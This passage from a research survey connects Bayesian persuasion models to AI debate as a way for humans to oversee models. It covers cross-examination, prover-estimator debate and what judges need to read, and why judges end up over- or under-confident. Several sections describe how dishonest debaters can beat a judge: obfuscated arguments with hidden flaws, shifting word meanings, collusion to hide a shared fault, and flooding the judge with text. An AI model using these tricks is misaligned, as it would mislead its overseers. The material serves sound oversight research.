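The general condition, which Gentzkow and Kamenica call Blackwell-connectedness, is that each sender can add exactly enough to whatever the others reveal to reach any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. They prove that rivals never reveal less than colluders would, whatever the senders want, if and only if this condition holds. If colluders would reveal more than the rivals do, at least one sender must prefer the colluders' outcome, and under the condition that sender can bring it about alone. When the condition fails, rivalry reduces information for some sender preferences but not for all.

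Giving both sides the same limit doesn't satisfy the condition. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two food firms that can each test the safety of genetically modified ingredients, up to the same maximum precision. The firm that uses the ingredients benefits from certainty, so it tests as much as it can, while its rival benefits from doubt and runs no tests. If the firms had colluded, both would have tested to the maximum, and the public would have known more. Two debaters with equal word limits are in a similar position if neither has room for all the evidence they could present together.

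### Strictly opposed debaters

Unlike the drug firms, which shared an interest in winning over cautious consumers, debaters usually have no common interest, because one wins exactly when the other loses. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show how much this conflict matters when each side investigates independently.

The prosecutor's best investigation flagged all 30 guilty defendants in every hundred, along with 30 innocent ones. If the defence can investigate too, it can order a test that proves the guilt of three of the 30 guilty defendants and gives the same inconclusive result for everyone else. Three clients are then convicted, but the other flagged defendants now include 27 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Their chance of guilt drops from 50 percent to 47 percent, so the judge acquits them all. Convictions fall from 60 to three.

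If he had expected this test, he would have flagged only 27 innocent defendants. The chance of guilt after a flag and an inconclusive test would then be exactly one half, and he would win 57 convictions. The defence could then respond with a slightly different test, and so on.

This contest can only end in full disclosure. The prosecutor can guarantee himself 30 convictions by revealing everything, and the defence can hold him to 30 in the same way, so every equilibrium produces exactly 30. But if the prosecutor flags even one innocent defendant along with the guilty, the defence can hold him below 30. If the defence leaves even one guilty defendant unproven, the prosecutor can get more than 30. In equilibrium, then, neither side leaves any doubt that the other could exploit.

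Ravindran and Cui prove that with two states, this happens in every equilibrium unless both sides are indifferent to what the judge learns. With more states, a judge who chooses from a fixed list of verdicts still learns enough to choose correctly, although the senders may withhold details that wouldn't affect her choice. The result nearly holds when the senders' interests are nearly opposed. It also holds in most cases when each side can only repeat an imperfect test, provided it can do so without limit.

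It fails when one side can't produce the missing evidence. Suppose the prosecutor holds the only samples in half of the cases, and everyone knows which half. The judge is always right in the cases the defence can investigate. In the others, the prosecutor returns to his old design and she is right 70 percent of the time, so her overall accuracy is 85 percent.

Restricting the evidence can make two opponents less informative together than either would be alone. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, each sender can choose only a strong test, a very weak test or no test. Either sender alone would move the judge from even odds to roughly 25 or 75 percent. When they compete, both choose the very weak test, because it is enough to spoil the other's strong one, and the judge ends up between 47 and 53 percent. The example is contrived, since each sender gains only if the judge reaches certain exact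 probabilities, but it shows that opposed interests alone don't guarantee that debaters reveal more.

### A judge who pays for attention

In all of these models, the judge effortlessly absorbs whatever the senders reveal. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) considers a doctor who must choose between two drugs and has too little time to read all the research. Each drug is good with probability μ, independently of the other. Each drug's maker decides how much its published research reveals about the drug. The doctor reads about one drug as closely as she likes, then decides whether to read about the other. She gains 1 if she picks a good drug and 0 otherwise.

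Reading changes her probability that a drug is good from μ to some new value *x*. Her cost of attention is

*C* = *k* × E[(*x* − μ)²],

where E is the average over the results she might find. A quick skim leaves *x* close to μ and costs little, and a larger *k* makes all learning more expensive.

If both makers publish everything and *k* is high enough, the doctor reads about only one drug. She stops when her probability that the drug is good reaches either μ + 1/(4*k*) or μ − 1/(4*k*). If the probability has risen, she prescribes that drug, and if it has fallen, she prescribes the other without reading about it.

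Suppose the first maker withholds some information. The doctor can read about the other drug instead, since its maker still publishes everything. Because she only has to choose between the two, learning about one drug substitutes for learning about the other. Her choice is as good as before, and each maker's chance of a sale is unchanged, so the first maker gains nothing by withholding.

Jain and Whitmeyer prove that full disclosure by both makers is an equilibrium exactly when *k* is above 1/2 and μ lies between 1/(4*k*) and 1 − 1/(4*k*). The doctor then gets as much information as she would choose if she controlled the research. A single maker facing a doctor with a fixed standard would never disclose everything.

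When *k* is 1/2 or less, full disclosure is not an equilibrium. If attention takes no effort, a doctor who learns for certain that the first drug is bad chooses the other immediately. The first maker does better by leaving a little doubt in its bad news, so that she checks the other drug and comes back if that one is certainly bad. When attention takes a little effort, that doubt is no longer enough to make her check the other drug. But she now sometimes reads about both drugs, and the maker she reads second can gain by publishing good news that is weaker but more frequent.

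The doctor can still choose to get very little information. The table shows what happens when μ is 0.5. The row for free attention describes an equilibrium in which each maker's research is equally likely to move her belief to any probability between 0 and 1.

| Cost *k* | What the makers publish | Her probability after reading about a drug | Chance she picks a good drug | Her payoff after costs |
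|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part of what they could | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | Everything | 8% or 92% | 71% | 0.60 |
| 1 | Everything | 25% or 75% | 62.5% | 0.56 |
| 5 | Everything | 45% or 55% | 52.5% | 0.51 |

When reading takes moderate effort, the doctor makes slightly better choices because the makers are more open, but she would still be better off if reading took no effort. When it takes a lot of effort, the makers publish everything and she reads almost none of it. However much effort reading takes, there is also an equilibrium in which the makers publish nothing useful. The doctor expects this and doesn't read, so neither maker would gain by publishing more.

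Applying the result to AI debate requires changing the model. The two drugs can both be good or both be bad, but in a debate between two opposing answers, one side is right exactly when the other is wrong, so evidence about either answer settles the whole question. If both debaters can supply that evidence, a judge who finds one evasive can learn everything from the other. By the same substitution argument, full disclosure should be an equilibrium even when attention is free. The equilibrium in which the judge doesn't read and the debaters don't inform her would remain.

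### Debaters who know only their own side

Sometimes each debater knows whether its own answer is right but not whether its opponent's is. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each know whether their own product is good but not whether the other's is. A buyer can choose seller A, seller B or neither. She gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a bad one and gets 0 if she doesn't buy. Each seller wants the sale regardless of quality and commits in advance to a rule for what to report.

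Suppose the buyer simply makes the best choice given what she has heard, and picks A with probability *p* when the two look equally good. Honest reporting by both sellers is an equilibrium exactly when

*p* × P(both good) ≥ P(only A good), and

(1 − *p*) × P(both good) ≥ P(only B good).

A seller who exaggerates wins extra sales when the other product is bad. But exaggeration makes the buyer trust the seller's good reports less, so the seller loses sales when both products are good and the buyer is certain about the other one. Sellers are therefore honest only if both products are often good. If all four combinations are equally likely and *p* is 1/2, a seller who always claims its product is good makes a sale 50 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for an honest seller.

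Two opposing answers can't both be right, but if both can be wrong, nothing deters a debater from exaggerating. Suppose that in 100 cases, A is right in 40, B is right in 40, and neither is right in 20. If A is honest, it admits to being wrong in 60 cases. B can then claim to be right in all 60, and the judge accepts because the claim is true in 40 of them. B wins 60 cases instead of 40, and the judge accepts a wrong answer in 20. If exactly one answer were always right, A's honesty would have told the judge which one.

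Teja and colleagues show that the judge can remove this incentive for any prior if she commits to a different decision rule. Under one such rule, she chooses A with a probability equal to her posterior that only A is good, plus a share *p* of her posterior that both are, and she treats B the same way with the remaining share 1 − *p*. In the debate example, B's blanket claim would leave the judge two-thirds sure, so she would accept it two-thirds of the time. B would win 40 of the 60 cases, the same as if it had been honest. Since posteriors average to the prior, no reporting strategy can raise a sender's average chance of winning. If both senders are honest, the judge knows the truth and the rule does not make her decision any worse.

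This rule only makes the senders indifferent, so they may also settle on uninformative reports. A stricter rule, which also meets Teja and colleagues' conditions, accepts an answer only when the judge is certain. B's blanket claim would win nothing under that rule, but a judge who can never be quite certain would reject every answer, including the right ones. Teja and colleagues assume the judge calculates her posteriors perfectly. They leave open how errors would affect the outcome, and they haven't tested their rules on people or AI models.

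### Choosing which expert to hear

In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) allow almost any correlation between what the senders want and what the judge wants. Each sender commits to a rule for what to report, and the judge compares these rules before choosing one sender to hear. In every equilibrium, she learns all she needs to make the right decision.

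In their example, a policy is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each of two experts usually wants the government to adopt it whether or not it is good, but has a small chance of sharing the policymaker's aims. If that chance is 10 percent, a policymaker with only one expert decides correctly 55 percent of the time. If she listens to two experts, she is right only about 60 percent of the time in one equilibrium. If she instead compares the experts' rules and hears only one expert, she is always right.

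The experts compete for the policymaker's choice. If one offers an incomplete rule, the other can copy it and reveal more of the truth in cases where his interests match hers. Both he and the policymaker prefer the improved rule, so an incomplete one can always be beaten.

This argument works only if each expert has some chance, however small, of wanting what the policymaker wants. If the chance is zero, both can recommend the policy every time, and she is right only half the time. Two debaters with fixed, opposing sides don't meet this condition, because the one defending the wrong answer never wants the judge to be right. A developer might create such a chance by occasionally rewarding a model for the judge's accuracy without telling its rival. The models would also have to be bound by reporting rules that the judge could inspect and compare.

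### What an AI debate has to supply

The optimistic results depend on opposed rewards, equal access to evidence, the absence of collusion and a judge who can take in the reply. Opposed rewards are the easiest to arrange, because a developer can score one debater's win as the other's loss. But the rewards are no longer opposed if the judge can reject both answers and leave both sides with nothing. The debaters then resemble the drug firms, whose customers could choose not to buy.

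Equal access is harder to arrange when one model did the work under dispute. If an AI agent ran an experiment and its critic sees only the written report, the critic lacks evidence that the agent has. It would need the data, the logs and enough computing power to rerun the analysis. Using two copies of the same model gives both sides similar abilities, but both may miss the same flaws, and then neither can reveal them.

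Debaters that care only about winning can't both gain from colluding, since their combined reward is fixed. They could both gain if training had also taught them to value something else, such as keeping the judge from discovering a fault they share. Even without colluding, debaters may reveal less when they speak in turn. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a sender may hold back a fact it would like known because revealing it would provoke others to reveal more. Ravindran and Cui find that having senders move simultaneously guarantees full disclosure in at least as many cases as having them move in sequence, even when the senders are strictly opposed. Taking turns can still help when each debater may present only one fact, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's game.

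Finally, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out another with useless messages, so a sender can do no worse than stay silent. But a language model can write more than a person can read. Jain and Whitmeyer's doctor copes with long documents by reading about one drug and ignoring the other. A judge can do the same only if one debater's case makes sense without the other's, and a rebuttal to a long technical argument often can't be understood without reading that argument.

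## Letting the opponent choose what is checked

A judge can avoid reading a long argument by letting the opponent choose a single step and checking only that. Researchers call this cross-examination. In theory, it lets a judge settle very large disputes with very little reading, but only if the opponent can find the flaw.

### One disputed step

Suppose Alice adds up a million entries in a company's accounts and writes down the running total after each one. Bob, her opponent, can point to one line where he says the running total doesn't equal the previous total plus the new entry. The judge checks that addition. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right or if Bob points to nothing.

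If Alice did the work honestly, every line is right and Bob has no error to point to. If her final total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, because a million correct additions would have produced the right total. Bob can find that line by repeating the sum. The honest debater wins in both cases. A judge who picked one line at random would catch a single false line only one time in a million.

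The term originally meant something different. In the 2019 experiments described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues let a debater question separate copies of its opponent that couldn't communicate with each other. Dishonest debaters had been making vague claims and deciding later what they meant. Questioning forced them to settle on a meaning in advance or risk having their copies contradict each other.

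*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies the one-step check to work that depends on human judgement. Its example is a model that drafts contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts can't read every draft in full during training. But if the model writes out its reasoning in steps a person could judge, its opponent can pick the step it disputes, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgements then stays the same however long the contract is. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task does, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

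In the informal version of this method, a second model critiques the first model's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, which calls a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version without reading the program. Li and colleagues note that developers have used a similar method at large scale to train models in mathematics, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

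An informal critic can point out a flaw that doesn't affect the conclusion, so the judge also has to decide how much it matters. In the formal version, the debaters agree in advance that one failed step loses the debate.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits (0s or 1s) of a debate a judge has to read. They represent the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". Suppose Alice says the circuit outputs 0 and Bob says it outputs 1.

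1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can name that gate instead.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then looks up the output Alice wrote for it and its two inputs.

The number of bits the judge reads, which they call the debate query complexity, is therefore at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3.

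In a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, naming one gate takes 20 bits and looking up the three values takes three more, so the judge reads 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit, so a circuit with about a billion gates requires 33 bits.

No other method can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can read at most 2^*k* different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must be able to read any of them, so *k* must be at least log₂ *n*. A judge who chooses positions at random and accepts an error rate of one third must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

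The method also extends to debates with many rounds. Irving and colleagues had shown that ideal debaters can lead a judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In the 2026 version, Alice also writes out the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows in proportion to log₂ *n* for every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, but the number can be a few times higher. For example, the formula gives about 63 bits if the judge's original calculation would have taken a circuit of *n*³ gates.

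These numbers measure only how much the judge reads. Alice still has to write down more than a million values, and Bob has to check them. Deciding whether a contract clause is enforceable also takes a person much more work than reading one bit.

The theorem assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, that the judge applies a fixed rule without error, and that everyone knows the layout of the circuit. For a circuit of moderate size, the debaters only need enough power to run it. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, no realistic model could act as either debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate also requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic.

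### When neither side can find the flaw

A debater often can't write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach its answer by a short calculation that people can't judge, while the version they could judge is too long for the model to produce.

The debaters can instead narrow the dispute in stages. In the accounting example, Alice would state only the total at the halfway point, and Bob would say which half contains the mistake. After 20 such rounds, they would reach a single addition for the judge to check. But Bob has to know in every round which half is wrong.

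Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can exploit a rule that lets the opponent choose which claims are checked. In their experiments, people debated physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a few flaws that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

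The standard illustration uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims the number is prime. She splits the range from 2 to its square root, where the smaller factor must lie, into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, she splits the part he picked into ten again. After six rounds, his chance of having guessed right every time is one in a million.

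The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Checking a single step will almost certainly not distinguish an honest argument from a dishonest one, since nearly every step in the dishonest argument is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to reject the argument about primes, because it looks so different from an honest proof. But as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments that resembled honest ones for every physics question they studied. They chose a related claim that sounded like something an honest debater would say and had about an even chance of being true, argued that it supported the wrong answer, and then defended the claim in the same way. In the honest arguments they laid out for comparison,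 about 30 claims covered less than half of the case. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

In information design terms, Bob is silent when he names no flaw, and what the judge can infer from that depends on how likely he was to find one. Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that Bob finds the flaw in a wrong argument with probability *f*. If he names none, the probability that she is wrong is (1 − *f*)/(2 − *f*). This is zero if he always finds the flaw, 9 percent if he finds it nine times out of ten, and 47 percent if he finds it one time in ten. The theorem about reading 23 bits covers only the case where he always finds it.

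Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. So the argument must either be short or have a conclusion that holds unless there are many flaws.

### Betting on where the argument is weak

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. A round works as follows:

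1. Alice, the prover, breaks the disputed claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for every combination of these claims being true or false.
3. Alice picks the claim she thinks he has misjudged most and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. The next round is about that claim. In the last round, a person judges the claim that remains.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she named, and she loses if they contradict it in the other direction. The reward depends on the size of the contradiction. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

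In the example with primes, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true, but is still certain that the number isn't prime. If Alice picks a claim and says his estimate is too low, she is probably right, but he is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that claim's range into ten again, he is typically off by one point. She gains very little because she can't find the flaw either.

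A dishonest Bob could use the same estimates against a correct argument. If the number were prime, an honest Alice could still show only small errors in his estimates. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The argument with ten ranges has a ρ of 10, since a 10 percent doubt about each range can make the conclusion certainly false. An argument that software works can have a lower ρ if it rests on many overlapping tests, so that no single test is essential.

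The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob gives false estimates early, he must eventually contradict himself or disagree with the human judge. By then, the reward Alice earns for exposing him outweighs everything she lost earlier.

An honest Alice with a stable argument is therefore guaranteed a minimum average reward. A dishonest Alice earns less on average, whether or not her argument is stable. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. A 2025 safety plan by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that stability may therefore be necessary for debate to be useful but not for it to be safe.

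The guarantee holds only on average across questions, so it allows some wrong answers. It also assumes that Bob can adapt to whatever strategy Alice uses, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice. They prove that a good enough Bob exists by describing a procedure that would produce one, but the procedure requires the right answers, so developers can't run it. Their proven upper limit on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The original proof contained an error in how it defined stability, which three of the authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

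Prover-estimator debate also fails to catch a debater who changes the meaning of a word from one claim to another. UK AISI notes that cross-examination does catch this.

### Choosing checks by how much they matter

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random for the next round. He doesn't need to know which claims are false.

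In their example, Alice says that most of the published papers on a topic support a certain statistical assumption. Suppose there are 90 papers and she says that 60 of them support it. If her majority claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 15 of the 60. Checking one of those 60 at random therefore has at least a 15/60, or 1/4, chance of finding a lie. The chance that ten independent checks all miss is at most (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent, so they find a lie at least 94 percent of the time.

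If she instead says 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false report could change the result. The table shows how the chance of catching her depends on the size of the majority she claims, if she lies about as few papers as possible.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the majority claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | Chance that ten independent checks do |
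|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 99.9% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 95% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 87% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 68% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 18% |

In the last case, Bob would have to check 47 of the 50 papers to have a 94 percent chance of finding the lie, and all 50 to be certain. The protocol instead lets him reject the argument as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each claim a weight of zero or more. In every set of claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. In the example with 90 papers, Alice would have to be wrong about 15 of the 60 supporting papers to overturn the majority, so each of the 60 gets a weight of 1/15 and ρ is 4. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, one error is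 enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If every step of an argument has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps.

Bob picks each claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, enough of her claims must be false to overturn it, so the weights of her false claims add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. He can find the best weights with a linear programme, the method Glazer and Rubinstein used to design the judge's rule. The same ρ appears in prover-estimator debate.

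Suppose the argument has *d* levels and the sensitivity is at most ρ at each. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying with a false claim at each level, so he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 runs are enough to catch a false answer 95 percent of the time. By comparison, if each claim rested on 90 others, the full argument would have 729,000 claims at the bottom. About ρ^*d* × log *n* runs, where *n* is the length of the question, make the chance of missing a false answer very small.

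An honest Alice wins every run if she can keep her argument below the sensitivity limit. The guarantees also apply to each individual question, whereas those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice during training.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose an argument has *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a verifier may ask *m* questions about human judgement. However the verifier chooses the questions, there is a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they changed, and the verifier has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of asking about any of them. To be right 95 percent of the time whether or not those answers have changed, the verifier needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* questions. For a sensitivity of 4 and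 three levels, that is 58 questions, about a third of the number of runs above.

This lower bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. It counts both the questions people answer and those Bob answers himself by predicting human judgement. If Bob predicts well, he could therefore do most of the search and leave the judge only the claim he expects to be false, but this would not reduce the total amount of searching.

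The bound assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer might settle many of them. It also assumes that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask about particular cases. Chen and colleagues show that this second assumption matters, because if the answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern, the judge needs only one question and no opponent. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe human judgement precisely enough for such methods. Chen and colleagues also show that spot checks are enough, without an opponent, if a small share of wrong answers wouldn't change the result.

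### How the guarantees differ from those in economics

In the economic models, the judge usually has a prior and tries to minimise the average error. The courtroom prosecutor exploited this by grouping 30 innocent defendants with 30 guilty ones, so that the judge convicted them all. A debater can't do this under Li and colleagues' protocol, because every false answer loses with high probability, however many true ones the debater gives.

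This protection throws away some useful evidence. Suppose a judge has good reason to think that each report of a supporting paper has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, and that the other reports are accurate. If Alice lists 50 supporting papers out of 99, the chance that all 50 reports are right is about 60 percent. A judge who only needs the answer to be more likely right than wrong would accept it, but the protocol would reject it as too sensitive. The judge's assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes but not for a debater that chooses where to lie.

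The theorem about reading 23 bits assumes that the human judge never makes a mistake. When the opponent chooses the check, even a low average error rate may offer little protection. If a judge wrongly rejects one in every thousand correct steps, an honest argument with a million steps contains about a thousand that the judge would reject. A dishonest Bob who can predict these errors only has to point to one. Asking several people helps if their errors are independent. If each of five people is wrong 10 percent of the time, their majority is wrong about 1 percent of the time, but this doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. UK AISI likewise expects random errors to cancel out during training and is concerned about systematic ones.

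The 2023 protocol has a version for judgements that vary at random. Alice states the probability that a person would approve each step, and Bob can dispute one of these probabilities. The judge then samples that judgement many times. In the form given in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It is 192 × *d*² × log 100, where *d* is 150 times a measure of how strongly small errors affect the result. If that measure is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples. A tighter proof might reduce this number, but as it stands, only a model that imitates human judgement could supply so many.

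The two approaches also differ in what they require of the judge. In the computer science results, success means a correct verdict, which is enough to decide which model gets the reward. The economic models focus on the judge's posterior, which someone needs to decide how far to rely on an answer. Cross-examination does little to help the judge form that posterior, and the judge may mistake the one step they see for a typical one, even though a hostile opponent chose it. Holland and colleagues point out that even a correct verdict doesn't settle what else the judge comes to believe.

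## How judges come to trust a debate too much or too little

A judge who assumes that one disputed step is typical misunderstands how she came to see it. If she had the right prior, knew how the debaters behave and applied Bayes' rule, she would be calibrated whatever they did. Systematic overconfidence or underconfidence therefore requires a wrong model. The judge may misunderstand how the debaters choose evidence, how skilled they are, how the pieces of evidence are related, what the evidence implies or how often checks fail.

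### Ten claims and a few checks

An invented example shows how large these errors can be. Alice and Bob defend opposite answers, one of which is right, and each lists ten supporting claims. Eight of the claims for the right answer are true, as are four of the claims for the wrong one. The judge knows these totals and initially gives each debater a 50 percent chance of being right, but only the debaters know which claims are true. Each check reveals with certainty whether one claim is true.

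Suppose Alice chooses which of her claims the judge checks, and she chooses true ones. A naive judge treats them as a random sample from her list. The first claim would then pass with probability 8/10 if Alice were right and 4/10 if she were wrong, so after it passes, the judge puts the odds that she is right at 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A second random claim would pass with probability 7/9 or 3/9, so a second pass raises the judge's confidence to 82 percent. It rises to 93 percent after three passes and 99 percent after four.

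The correct probability that Alice is right stays at 50 percent through the first four checks, because she has four true claims to offer even if she is wrong. The fifth check settles the question, since only the side that is right has a fifth true claim. But a naive judge who sees four passes and then a failure still gives Alice a 96 percent chance of being right, because the side that is right also has some false claims. The judge needs a third failure, on the seventh check, to see that Alice is wrong.

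The table also gives the judge's average score under Michael and colleagues' logarithmic scoring rule, without its penalty for extra rounds. A judge who always says 50 percent scores −1, and one who is certain and right scores 0.

| Checks picked by Alice | Naive judge's belief in Alice if she is right | The same if Alice is wrong | Naive judge's average score | Well-informed judge's average score |
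|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | −1.08 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 82% | 82% | −1.39 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | −3.09 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | −2.30 | 0 |
| 6 | 100% | 82% | −1.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The naive judge thus scores worse with one to six checks than with none. The checks can also lead her to worse decisions. Suppose that accepting a right answer gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses 4, and declining to decide gives 0, so she should accept only if she is at least 80 percent sure. Without checks, she declines and loses nothing. With two to six checks, she accepts every answer, half of them wrong, and loses 1.5 on average.

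### Who picked the claims

Now suppose Bob picks which of Alice's claims the judge checks, and he picks a false one. The naive judge treats it as a random pick, which would fail with probability 2/10 if Alice were right and 6/10 if she were wrong, so the judge lowers the probability that Alice is right to 25 percent. A second failure lowers it to 6 percent. The correct probability is again 50 percent after either failure, because Bob can find two false claims even if Alice is right. A third failure would prove Alice wrong, and a pass on the third check would prove her right.

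In the formal version of cross-examination, one false step is enough to reject an argument, because an honest argument contains none. Most long answers from an AI model contain some errors even when the conclusion is right, so a judge who applies the same rule to them will reject many correct conclusions.

If the claims to check are chosen at random, the naive judge's calculation becomes correct. Suppose the judge checks one random claim from Alice's list in each of 100 debates. The claim passes in 60 debates, and Alice is right in 40 of those (67 percent). It fails in the other 40, and she is right in 10 of those (25 percent).

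Random checks aren't always the most informative, however. The next table shows how often a judge with the right model reaches the right verdict.

| Checks of Alice's list | Random draw picks | Alice picks | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 87% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 88% | 100% | 100% |

A judge who can check only one or two claims should pick them at random. If she can check three, she should let Bob choose them, as long as she knows that he chose them and how many errors a debater on the correct side usually makes. In practice she rarely knows how many errors to expect, which is a reason to prefer random checks even when she can check more than two claims.

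The judge can also let both debaters choose from their own lists. If she checks the same number of claims on each side, the naive errors cancel. Three passes for Alice multiply the odds in her favour by 14, and three passes for Bob divide them by 14, which correctly leaves the judge at 50 percent. If she checks three of Alice's claims and only one of Bob's, she ends up 88 percent confident in Alice without good reason. Checking equal numbers prevents false confidence, but the judge learns nothing until the fifth check on each side, when the debater who is wrong runs out of true claims.

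Real people often reason like the naive judge. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* studied cases in which a source decides whether to pass on information by comparing it with what the audience already believes. A substantial share of participants considered only the information they received and used its average as their estimate for the whole population. Economists call this error selection neglect.

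### What a judge makes of silence

Suppose the judge offers Alice five checks and Alice names only four claims, all of which pass. If Alice were right, she would have named a fifth, so the judge should put the probability that she is right at zero. A judge who considers only the four passes and ignores the missing claim stays at 99 percent.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how people interpret missing information, using a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Developers can give human judges such feedback by having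 them practise on debates with known answers.

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, offer a general model of the mistake. Each player correctly predicts how often other players take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. After seeing an action, a player's belief is

(1 − χ) × (correct posterior) + χ × (prior).

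At χ = 0 the player reasons correctly, and at χ = 1 the player learns nothing from what others choose to do.

In their example, a buyer can offer $1,000 for a used car that is equally likely to be worthless or good. A good car is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, so the seller agrees to the price only if the car is worthless. The buyer should infer from the seller's agreement that the car is worthless. A cursed buyer instead thinks the car is good with probability χ/2 and so values it at $1,500 × χ. If χ is above 2/3, the buyer pays $1,000 for a worthless car.

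The same mistake makes unravelling stop early. If Milgrom's salesmen have products graded from 1 to 10 and χ is 0.4, the sellers of the three worst products stay silent in equilibrium. These products average 2, but buyers estimate 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 3.4, so even the seller with a 3 does better by saying nothing. Eyster and Rabin make a similar prediction about politicians who can reveal or conceal their pasts, and find support for it in data from an earlier experiment.

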